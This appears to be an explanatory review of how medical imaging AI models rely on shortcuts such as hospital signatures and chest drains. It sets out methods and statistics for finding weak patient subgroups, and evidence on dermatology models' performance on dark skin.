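Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, dyed slices of tissue. Hospitals prepare, dye and scan these slices in slightly different ways, so the digital images carry traces of where they came from. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in slides from more than 3,000 patients, each with one of six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that many hospitals contributed to.

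A network trained to identify which hospital a slide came from had an average AUC between 0.96 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standard methods for evening out colours lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.85. *Biased data, biased AI* supports this finding with 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained only to classify cancers could be used to identify the institution with over 86% accuracy.

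A model can use these traces as a shortcut when hospitals also have different patients. In the breast cancer data, ancestry, tumour subtype and the share of patients whose disease progressed within three years varied between hospitals. A model could score above chance on any of these by recognising the hospital and giving the most common answer there.

Howard and colleagues measured how much this affected test scores by running three-fold cross-validation in two ways. The standard version stratified patients by the feature to be predicted and ignored the hospital, so slides from one hospital could be in both the training and test data. The site-preserving version kept all of a hospital's slides in one fold, and an optimisation program grouped the hospitals so that the proportions of the predicted feature were as equal as possible across folds. The folds were as balanced as in the standard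 version for 32 of the 58 features tested and seriously uneven for only 7, so for most features the two versions differed mainly in whether the model had trained on slides from the hospitals it was tested on.

| Feature predicted from the slide | AUC, standard split | AUC, site-preserving split |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.64 | 0.42 |
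| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Replacing the standard split with a site-preserving split lowered AUC by an average of 0.069 across the 58 features. Of the 56 features that were predictable with the standard split, 51 had a lower AUC with the site-preserving split, and 20 were no longer predictable.

The drop was small or absent for most features that pathologists can see in the tissue. Predictions of tumour grade in head and neck cancer and of HER2, a protein used to guide breast cancer treatment, were unaffected. The shortcut affected scores most when the image contained little real evidence about the answer. In those cases, a high score would also be most surprising and most publishable.

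Some of the declines may have other causes. Howard and colleagues note that several of the mutations were rare, so their AUCs could have changed by chance. If a real biological pattern occurs at only one hospital, a site-preserving split also prevents the model from using it. The method is useful mainly as a check before external validation, because it needs no new patients.

### A pneumothorax model that did well without drains

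*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents the best evidence that a model can avoid the chest-drain problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, on 2,557 examinations from Australia and the US. Three specialist radiologists had labelled each examination. They analysed simple pneumothorax separately from tension pneumothorax, which they defined as a pneumothorax that pushes the central structures of the chest to the other side.

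| Test cases | AUC, simple pneumothorax | AUC, tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Patient not upright | 0.968 | 0.995 |

They counted a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and the confidence intervals ruled out a drop that large in every subgroup. The result for images without drains is the most important, because a model that relied on drains would do badly on them. The older model's AUC for pneumothorax without a drain was 0.77. The two studies used different test sets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

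Seah and colleagues attribute the result to detailed training labels. The program had learned to recognise drains, fractures and air under the skin as separate findings, so it was less likely to confuse them with a pneumothorax. Body position was the only one of the four features without a training label, and patients who were not upright had the largest drop. The researchers call this evidence circumstantial because a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

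This is good evidence that a model need not depend on drains. But the study provides little evidence about features nobody has recorded, because the developers had already labelled three of the four features it tested. The test images also came from the same population as the training images. Only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces had no drain, and the researchers acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect subtle differences.

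Annalise.ai, which makes the program, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were employees or on secondment there. One of the nine was also one of the three radiologists who labelled the images. Oakden-Rayner, who had helped to expose the problem, was a co-author and declared no interests. These ties don't make the results wrong, but an independent test at other hospitals would be stronger evidence.

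### Shortcuts in recent models

The models described so far date from 2021 or earlier. Many newer ones learn from images and text together, often from far more data. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that shortcuts persist in many of them, though the size of the effect varies.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues repeated the chest-drain test on six models trained to match chest X-rays with written descriptions (*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, 2025). Five did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this isn't evidence of robustness because its AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was only 0.45.

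Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) later tested one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal features and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they compared images with drains only against each other, so the presence of a drain could not help to separate the classes. The drain labels are also doubtful. Software produced the labels for the images without pneumothorax and reported drains in 46% of them, compared with 63% of the pneumothorax images. If those labels were right, predicting pneumothorax from drains alone would give an AUC of only 0.59. The researchers examined five images by eye and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

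*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also found that medical devices influenced a model's answers. When a large multimodal model had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, one of the most influential concepts corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. A patient with these devices is probably ill, but the devices are not signs of lung disease. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that makes realistic changes to real X-rays, and its results suggest that models trained to detect many conditions at once may also use one condition as evidence for another.

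Even the question can contain a shortcut. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the words, scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that also received the X-ray. On a subset where the answer was always "yes", it scored 91.8%, higher than the three systems that made real use of the X-ray.

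The researchers then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient whose correct answer was the opposite. One medical system, LLaVA-Med-7B, still answered "yes" to everything. The four systems that used the image, including one that received no text, changed only about half of their previously correct answers. Some of the unchanged answers may come from poor image reading rather than a shortcut, since a weak model will often misjudge the new X-ray. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The study did not include the leading commercial models, which may do better.

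Hospital signatures also persist in pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports tests of ten large models that developers build diagnostic software on. The models' internal features identified the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. Errors in the diagnostic software showed that the hospital influenced its results, because it tended to confuse a cancer with other types from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 such models. None was fully robust, although those trained on more data tended to do better.

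Correlated biological features can lead a model to rely on the wrong one, even within one hospital. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, examines models that predict a tumour's molecular features from its appearance. Many of these features occur together, so a model can predict one by detecting another. The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* reports that accuracy often dropped substantially when the researchers tested the models within groups of patients who had the same related features.

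Developers can weaken a shortcut once they know about it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that makes pathology models less sensitive to differences in dyes and scanners. The training made every model tested more robust across hospitals and only slightly reduced their ability to tell tissue classes apart. The researchers could design it because they already knew that dyes and scanners were a problem.

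## How to look for subgroups nobody labelled

Someone had to label the chest drains before anyone could compare the pneumothorax model's results on cases with and without them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups. An expert can label more subclasses in the test set in advance or look for patterns in the model's errors, or an algorithm can sort the cases into groups. All three work on the test set alone, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

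### Labelling more subclasses in advance

Schema completion means extending a dataset's list of labels (its schema) before the test. An expert divides a broad class such as "fracture" into the subclasses that matter to doctors and labels every test case accordingly. The developer can then measure sensitivity for each subclass. Oakden-Rayner's group used this method to show that the hip-fracture model missed subtle fractures more often than other fractures. A professional body could also publish a standard list, so that developers of competing models would report on the same subclasses.

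The method misses every subclass that the expert leaves off the list. No list can cover every variation in patients, diseases and equipment, and a new treatment can make an old list incomplete. Labelling also takes a specialist's time, even when the subclasses turn out not to matter.

### Reviewing the model's errors

In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's missed cases and false alarms for a feature that many of them share. The expert then labels the whole test set for that feature, because it may be just as common among the cases the model got right. Oakden-Rayner noticed the missing chest drains this way.

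An audit takes less work than schema completion, since the expert labels only features that already look suspicious. But it depends on what the reviewer notices, and a rare subgroup produces few errors. In the invented skin test, the model missed only one cancer, which isn't enough to show a pattern.

People who look through a model's errors often misjudge which groups it does badly on. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students random samples of a model's errors on everyday photographs. The students described groups on which they thought the model did badly, and the researchers checked each description against other photographs that fitted it. Only 35% of the described groups had accuracy at least 20 percentage points lower than the whole class. A radiologist reviewing X-rays might do better, but would still need to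 check any suspected group on other X-rays.

### Sorting cases with an algorithm

Clustering, which groups similar cases, can automate part of the reviewer's work. Oakden-Rayner's group tried k-means, a simple method that assigns each case to the group with the nearest average. They used the model's internal features to divide the test images of one class into two to five groups, then looked for a pair of groups with very different error rates. They ignored groups of 100 images or fewer.

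For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably have spotted the difference quickly. Clustering failed on the bone X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Even when clustering works, it only produces a group of images with a high error rate, and an expert still has to work out what they have in common.

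### How Domino works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a more elaborate method, which several later studies of medical images have adapted. It has four steps:

1. Run every image through an outside model that has learned to match images with text. For photographs they used CLIP, whose training data were 400 million pairs of images and text. The output is a long list of numbers, and similar images get similar numbers. An outside model may register a tube or a printed tag that the tested model's own features barely reflect.
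2. Shorten the list to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most between images.
3. Fit a mixture model, which treats each image as a member of one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has its own typical features, its own mix of true classes and its own mix of answers from the tested model. The algorithm adjusts the clusters until they fit the data as well as possible.
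4. Return the clusters in which the model's answers differ most from the true classes. The program can also suggest a phrase that describes each one.

In the third step, the algorithm maximises this quantity:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{25}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

$z_i$ is the features of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true class and $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer. $P(S_j)$ is the share of images in cluster $j$, and the other terms measure how well the image fits that cluster. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between error and coherence. When $\gamma$ is zero, the algorithm groups images by appearance alone. A high $\gamma$ produces clusters with more errors, but their images may have little else in common.

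Suppose the model misses a cancer, and the image's features fit cluster A 20 times better than cluster B. In A, half the cases are cancers and half the model's answers are "not cancer". In B, both shares are 80%. If the clusters are equally large and $\gamma$ is 1, the case fits A about 8 times better overall (20 × 0.25 / 0.64). With $\gamma$ at 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it fits B about 600 times better.

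Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model with a known weak subgroup, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified the subgroup in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In some of the apparent failures, Domino may have found other weak subgroups that nobody had labelled. When a shortcut caused the weakness, sorting the cases by true class and model answer sometimes worked better than Domino. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers "a false sense of security".

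### Planted artefacts and a skin subgroup with 5% accuracy

A search for unknown subgroups is hard to evaluate because nobody knows which subgroups it should find. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, therefore began by creating known ones. They added bright vertical lines to some chest X-rays and a hospital tag to the corner of others. In the training data, both marks were more common on images with an enlarged heart, the condition the model had to detect, but in the test data they were equally common on images with and without it.

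The researchers treated the lines as a recorded feature and the tags as an unrecorded one. Comparing images with and without lines revealed some of the difference in accuracy but missed the larger differences that the tags caused. A simplified version of Domino, given no information about either mark, found clusters whose accuracies matched those of the planted subgroups. It does not use the true classes, so a hospital could also apply it to new, undiagnosed images.

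On the original X-rays, accuracy was about 90% in most of the discovered subgroups but below 60% in some. Grouping by recorded features such as age and sex did not reveal any subgroup with accuracy that low.

The most extreme result came from SLICE-3D, a collection of skin images. Among 68,496 test images, the method found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate. Because so few of these lesions were malignant, at least 680 of the errors must have been false alarms, in which the model called a benign lesion malignant.

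The clustering may have produced much of this result. For the skin images, Bissoto and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 50, so the algorithm tended strongly to group images on which the model had given the same answer. Where cancer is rare, most "malignant" answers are wrong, and a cluster of them will have low accuracy even if the lesions are of many kinds. However, the subgroups corresponded well to visible features such as lesion colour and size. A dermatologist would have to look at the 738 images to settle the question.

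### Fifteen subgroups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 223,228 chest X-rays in more detail in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They grouped 22,263 images into 15 clusters and measured the model's performance on another 22,281.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered subgroups and from 80% to 94% across the recorded ones. The abstract gives the upper figure for the discovered subgroups as 90%, but the results section gives 92%, which matches the best subgroup in the detailed table. The researchers then compared each subgroup with the recorded data to see what its images had in common. These are nine of the 15:

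| Subgroup | Main features in the recorded data | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive answers from the model | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive answers, back-to-front view, pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| A6 | None found | 88% | 22% | 96% | 0.82 |
| A4 | Tubes and other devices | 89% | 39% | 96% | 0.87 |
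| A14 | Tubes and other devices | 91% | 15% | 98% | 0.82 |
| A1 | Side view, healthy men | 91% | 44% | 97% | 0.87 |
| A13 | Side view | 85% | 50% | 91% | 0.82 |
| A7 | Back-to-front view | 92% | 44% | 96% | 0.89 |

Differences in prevalence could account for most of the range in accuracy. The share of images showing an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered subgroups, compared with 10% to 24% across the recorded subgroups. The model's overall sensitivity was 47% and its specificity was 94%. If both held in every subgroup, accuracy would be 90% at a prevalence of 8% and 65% at a prevalence of 61%.

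Bissoto and colleagues reply that prevalence cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% and AUC from 0.67 to 0.89. Neither metric depends on prevalence, but both can change when an algorithm groups cases by the model's answers. In A5, the model gave a positive answer for about 98% of the images, which guarantees high sensitivity and low specificity. The accuracy of 61% is therefore close to the share of positive answers that were correct. The overall figures imply that this share was roughly 58% across the whole test set, so A5 was not unusually bad. A5 was also the only subgroup whose AUC differed significantly from the rest, but selecting images with high scores tends to lower AUC too.

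The other subgroups are more informative. They were more strongly associated with how the X-ray was taken and the presence of medical devices than with patients' demographics. Devices can also explain differences that appear to be demographic. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, 2024) argues that a model's reliance on chest drains can account for a difference in its performance between men and women.

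Several subgroups remained unexplained. A6 was not strongly associated with any recorded feature, and none explained why the model gave so many positive answers in A5. A1 and A13 had similar profiles, but their accuracies differed by 6 points. A4 and A14 both contained many images with devices, but their sensitivities differed by 24 points. Part of these differences may again come from grouping by the model's answers, but an expert would need to examine the images to rule out an unrecorded feature.

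The clusters also depended on the outside model. With a version of CLIP trained on biomedical data, the performance differences were about as large, but four of the 15 subgroups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none for the general version.

Bissoto and colleagues also retrained the model to do better on a discovered subgroup, A10, without using labels for which images showed pacemakers. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

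### Estimating missing patient data from the images

A cluster with no obvious theme is hard for a doctor to act on. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that starts instead from features with familiar names, such as age, image quality and camera angle. It needs a large set of images without this information and a small set with it. Separate models estimate each feature from the image, and the small set shows how often those estimates are right. The developer can then compare performance between, for example, patients who appear to be in different age bands.

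The estimated groups agreed with the recorded ones for 83.3% of eye photographs, 81.7% of skin images and 70.5% of chest X-rays. A rival clustering method reached 84.2% on the chest X-rays. In the eye photograph experiments, most of the benefit came from having the real information for 2% to 5% of the images.

Errors in estimating who belongs to a group can hide a model's weakness, especially when the group is small. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a group that makes up 5% of patients, and on 90% of everyone else. If the estimate of who belongs to the group is right 80% of the time, only about 17% of the patients assigned to the group belong to it. Accuracy for the estimated group would be about 85%, so the 30-point gap would look like a gap of about 5 points. CAPRA's adjustments for uncertainty may reduce this problem but can't remove it. Li and colleagues say that the estimates are not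 a substitute for real patient data. CAPRA also can't find a feature that nobody has named.

### Searching combinations of recorded features

Sometimes the hospital has recorded all the relevant features, but nobody has thought to combine them. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this problem, called AFISP, in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. They tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The test data covered 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, mostly the patients' other illnesses.

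AFISP first uses those features to find the fraction of patients on whom the model does worst. It shrinks this fraction until performance falls below a chosen minimum, which happened here at about 10% of patients. A second algorithm then looks for rules of up to three features that describe these patients. Finally, for each rule, AFISP tests whether the model performs below the minimum on all patients who fit it.

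The result was 13 overlapping subgroups. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 for the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups were defined by two or more features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. When the researchers added more training data from the worst subgroup, the model improved both on that subgroup and overall.

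An older program, Slice Finder, checks every possible combination of features. It searched 34,716 pairs and reported 748 weak subgroups, including all 13 that AFISP found. In simulations with one planted subgroup, Slice Finder found it 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%, but AFISP is faster and gives a doctor a much shorter list to review.

### Weak subgroups that appear by chance

These searches used thousands of test cases. With a small test set, a search can easily find a subgroup on which the model looks weak only by chance. Suppose a model finds 80% of cancers of every kind, and a developer sorts 20 test cancers into five clusters of four without looking at the errors. Each cluster has an 18% chance of showing a sensitivity of 50% or less. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.82^5$, or about 63%. An algorithm that uses the errors to form its clusters, as Domino does, would produce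 such a cluster even more often.

Large searches also flag subgroups by chance. If a model were equally good for everyone, testing 34,716 combinations at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 1,700 of them. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 15 subgroups, each would need a p-value below 0.0033. This limits the chance of even one false discovery but makes real weaknesses harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), a paper on Slice Finder, compares the two and describes Bonferroni as conservative.

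A correction is difficult to apply when the same cases both suggest a subgroup and test it, because the developer may not know how many possibilities the algorithm has in effect tried. The solution is to use separate data for discovery and confirmation:

1. Divide the cases in two, keeping each patient's images together.
2. Search the discovery half in any way, and write down a fixed rule for each suspected subgroup.
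3. Apply those rules to the confirmation half and measure performance there.
4. Correct for the number of rules tested in the confirmation half, rather than for everything tried during the search.

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, built this procedure into a search program for tabular data. It compares each suspected subgroup with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class mix from the confirmation data, then corrects for multiple comparisons. On a large census dataset, 99 of 100 suspected subgroups passed with AUC as the performance measure. On a dataset of 690 credit applications, none of 41 did. When the program had fewer than 2,500 cases to search, almost none of the subgroups it found passed.

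Some of the rejected subgroups may have been real, since a small confirmation set often can't detect a true weakness. Suppose a developer divides the 20 skin cancers in half. In the discovery half, the model seems to miss cancers without dark pigment. The confirmation half contains three of these, and the model misses them all. If its true sensitivity for such cancers were 80%, the probability of three misses would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. That is convincing if the developer tested only this subgroup in the confirmation half. If the developer tested ten, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.5%, and the result would not meet it.

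Confirmation also protects against misreading a cluster. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study did better with clusters from Domino than with random errors, and 73% of their descriptions were correct. But a description that fitted more of the images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct. For three quarters of the clusters from Domino and a similar program, the three students who saw the cluster did not all describe the same group.

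### Subgroups too small to find

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested clustering on small sets of 300 chest X-rays in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They planted a weakness in a subgroup of 60 images, repeated this 100 times for each type of weakness, and looked at the ten images most typical of a cluster. The table shows how many of those ten belonged to that subgroup when the algorithm used image features, compared with the subgroup's share of all the model's errors.

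| Cause of the weakness | Share of the ten images | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | 57% | 47% |
| Few training images | 62% | 30% |
| Wrong training labels | 67% | 67% |

When the training labels were wrong, clustering was no better than looking at all the errors together. The results also make clustering look better than it would in practice, because Liu and colleagues used the known answers to choose the best of up to five clusters in each run. Adding recorded data to the image features helped when that data included the variable that defined the subgroup. When the labels were wrong and the clustering used only recorded data, more than half of the runs produced no valid cluster. Results improved when the planted subgroup made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%.

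The smallest subgroup in the 2026 study by Bissoto and colleagues had 223 images. Many real subgroups are much smaller, and a rare one may form no cluster at all. Domino describes each cluster with 128 averages and 128 measures of spread. Four images are too few to estimate these, so the algorithm will usually put them in a larger neighbouring cluster. Choosing more clusters would allow smaller ones, but would also produce more false discoveries.

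Neither an error audit nor a clustering algorithm can find a weakness in a subgroup that is missing from the test set. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly on patients with HIV but is tested on data with few or no such patients. Schema completion can at least expose the gap, because the expert's list comes from medical knowledge rather than from the test data. If the list includes cancers without dark pigment and the test set has none, the developer will see a count of zero and know to look for cases.

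## What more hospitals, devices and populations add

A developer whose test set has no skin cancers without dark pigment needs more images, and the easiest source is usually the hospital that supplied the existing ones. Ten times as many images from that hospital would make the confidence interval for the model's accuracy there about a third as wide. They would reveal little about its accuracy at other hospitals, where the cameras, patients and reasons for photographing a mole may all differ.

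Public collections of skin images have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) reports an audit of more than 1.1 million images. The collections grew exponentially, but the new information in them has more or less levelled off. They contain many common growths on fair skin, but only 5.8% of the images show dark skin and 3.0% come from children.

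### How many independent cases a test is worth

Cases from one hospital provide partly overlapping information. If a model misreads images from a certain camera, it will probably be wrong about many patients at the hospital that uses that camera. The hospital signatures in pathology slides can have the same effect.

Suppose a test has $n$ cases, with $m$ from each hospital, and let $r$ be the correlation between the model's results (right or wrong) on two cases from the same hospital. Each case is correlated with $m-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the measured accuracy by $1+(m-1)r$. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

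$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With 2,000 images from 4 hospitals, $m$ is 500. If $r$ is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so the images are equivalent to about 77 independent cases. With 40 hospitals, $m$ is 50 and the divisor is 3.45, so the same number of images is equivalent to about 580 independent cases.

| Correlation within a hospital | 4 hospitals, 500 images each | 40 hospitals, 50 images each |
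|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 334 | 1,342 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 580 |
| 0.10 | 39 | 339 |

For a model with 90% accuracy, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the average accuracy is then 3.4 points with 4 hospitals and 1.2 points with 40. A developer who ignored the correlation would report 0.7 points in both cases.

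Adding images from the same hospitals soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of hospitals divided by the correlation $r$. With one hospital and $r = 0.05$, the limit is 20, so going from 200 images to 2,000 raises the effective sample size only from 18 to 20.

For the sensitivity to a rare cancer, $m$ counts only the cancers. If 2% of the 2,000 images show one, there are 40 cancers. At the same correlation, they give as much information as 28 independent cases if they come from 4 hospitals, and as much as 40 if each comes from a different hospital. Using more hospitals helps here too, but the small number of cancers is the larger problem.

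Cases can also cluster by device. If the model's errors depend on the scanner, and the 40 hospitals use only 4 types of scanner, the 2,000 images may give as much information as 77 independent cases rather than 580. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, advise developers to collect enough cases from every type of equipment, or to build a model for one type and use it only on that type. They also warn that public datasets sometimes contain the same cases under different identifiers. A developer who combines such datasets may have fewer sources than it seems, and the same patient may end up in both the training and test data.

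### Predicting performance at an untested hospital

Testing at more hospitals gives a better estimate of the model's average accuracy, but a hospital considering buying the model wants to know how accurate it will be there. Even if the developer knew that the average was exactly 90%, a standard deviation of 7 points between hospitals would leave roughly one in twelve with an accuracy below 80%, and further tests elsewhere would not change that.

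The number of hospitals also limits what we can conclude from good results. If a model does well at all $k$ hospitals in a test, the share of hospitals where it would do badly could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/k}$, by the same reasoning as for a perfect score on $k$ cases. This upper limit is 53% with 4 hospitals and 7% with 40, regardless of how many patients each hospital contributes.

This calculation treats the hospitals as a random sample, but they rarely are. Drukker and colleagues point out that data tend to come from places that already archive images and develop models. A small rural clinic may differ from every hospital in the sample.

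### When a better model does worse

Developers usually choose the model that does best on their own data and expect it to do best elsewhere. This tends to be true on average, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the average can hide large groups of cases for which models that do better on the developers' data do worse.

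In their medical example, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed anything abnormal. They then tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from a different hospital system. Models that were more accurate on the original data were generally more accurate on the new data too, with a correlation of 0.85.

The researchers then looked for X-rays that broke this pattern, using a method they call OODSelect:

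1. Record whether each model is right about each new X-ray.
2. Give every X-ray a weight between 0 and 1, and calculate each model's accuracy on the weighted X-rays.
3. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between that accuracy and the original accuracy as low as possible, while keeping the number of selected X-rays close to a chosen target.
4. Check the selected X-rays on other models that played no part in the selection.

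A low correlation alone would not point to a shortcut, because some X-rays are hard or mislabelled. If nearly every model gets an X-ray wrong, a model's original accuracy makes no difference to its result. The researchers therefore compared their selection with the X-rays that the models most often got wrong, and with a random selection.

| X-rays selected | OODSelect | Most often wrong | Random |
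|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.37 | 0.84 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The strongly negative correlations mean that models with higher accuracy on the original data tended to do worse on these X-rays. A shortcut can produce this pattern, because a model that relies on it more gains accuracy on the original data but loses accuracy on patients for whom the shortcut is misleading. Difficulty alone does not produce it. The selected X-rays also differed from the rest in how often they showed medical devices, which fits the earlier evidence about chest drains. Choosing the images that looked least like the training data did not find groups with this pattern.

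In MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's researchers, says the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. The range covers seven tests, only three of them medical. The 6% comes from drawings of everyday objects and the 75% from chest X-rays. For tissue slides from two hospitals, the figures were about 25% and 40%.

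The paper's measure is less dramatic than the summary suggests. The percentages give the size of the largest group of cases for which the correlation between the models' overall accuracy and their average accuracy on the group was −0.3 or lower, so the best model overall need not have been the worst on that group. The better models also did not do worse on every one of the 55,000 X-rays in the group, and many of those X-rays may have little effect on the correlation. An algorithm chose the group to make the correlation negative, and a doctor has no simple rule for telling which patients belong to it. But the pattern held on models not used to choose the group, including models of a different design. A hospital that picks a model by its average accuracy may therefore be picking the one that relies most on a shortcut.

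### Dark skin and uncommon diseases

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of medical AI on a more varied population. It introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. DDI was the first public collection to include biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin.

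The researchers recorded each patient's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They matched lesions on dark skin to lesions on light skin by diagnosis, age, sex and date, so that any difference in accuracy would be less likely to come from something other than skin tone. They then tested how well three existing algorithms separated malignant from benign lesions. The table gives the AUCs.

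| Algorithm | Original test | All of DDI | Light skin (I–II) | Dark skin (V–VI) | Common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

DeepDerm was no better than chance on dark skin. Its sensitivity was 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin, while ModelDerm's was 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. Removing the uncommon diseases raised every algorithm's AUC, but not to its original level.

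Part of the overall drop probably comes from how the lesions in DDI were selected. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless, so the benign lesions in DDI are unusually hard to tell from cancer. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) note in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier version of the study, that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites, so an unfamiliar hospital is a less likely explanation for its drop.

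Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data) closed the gap between skin tones. After fine-tuning on DDI, DeepDerm had an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 algorithm had 0.74 and 0.77. Both algorithms were still far below their original scores.

Later models do much better on this collection. Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, report an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with a previous best of 87.4%. A program that called every lesion benign would score 74%. They trained their model on other DDI images and on synthetic images made from them, so the result does not show how well it would do on other collections. When they trained a model on real DDI images and tested it on a different collection, its accuracy was 60.5%, and synthetic images raised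 that to 74.4%. Results for the rarest diseases remain uncertain because there were only 6 test cases of diseases with one or two images in DDI. The model was right on 5 of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 44% to 97%.

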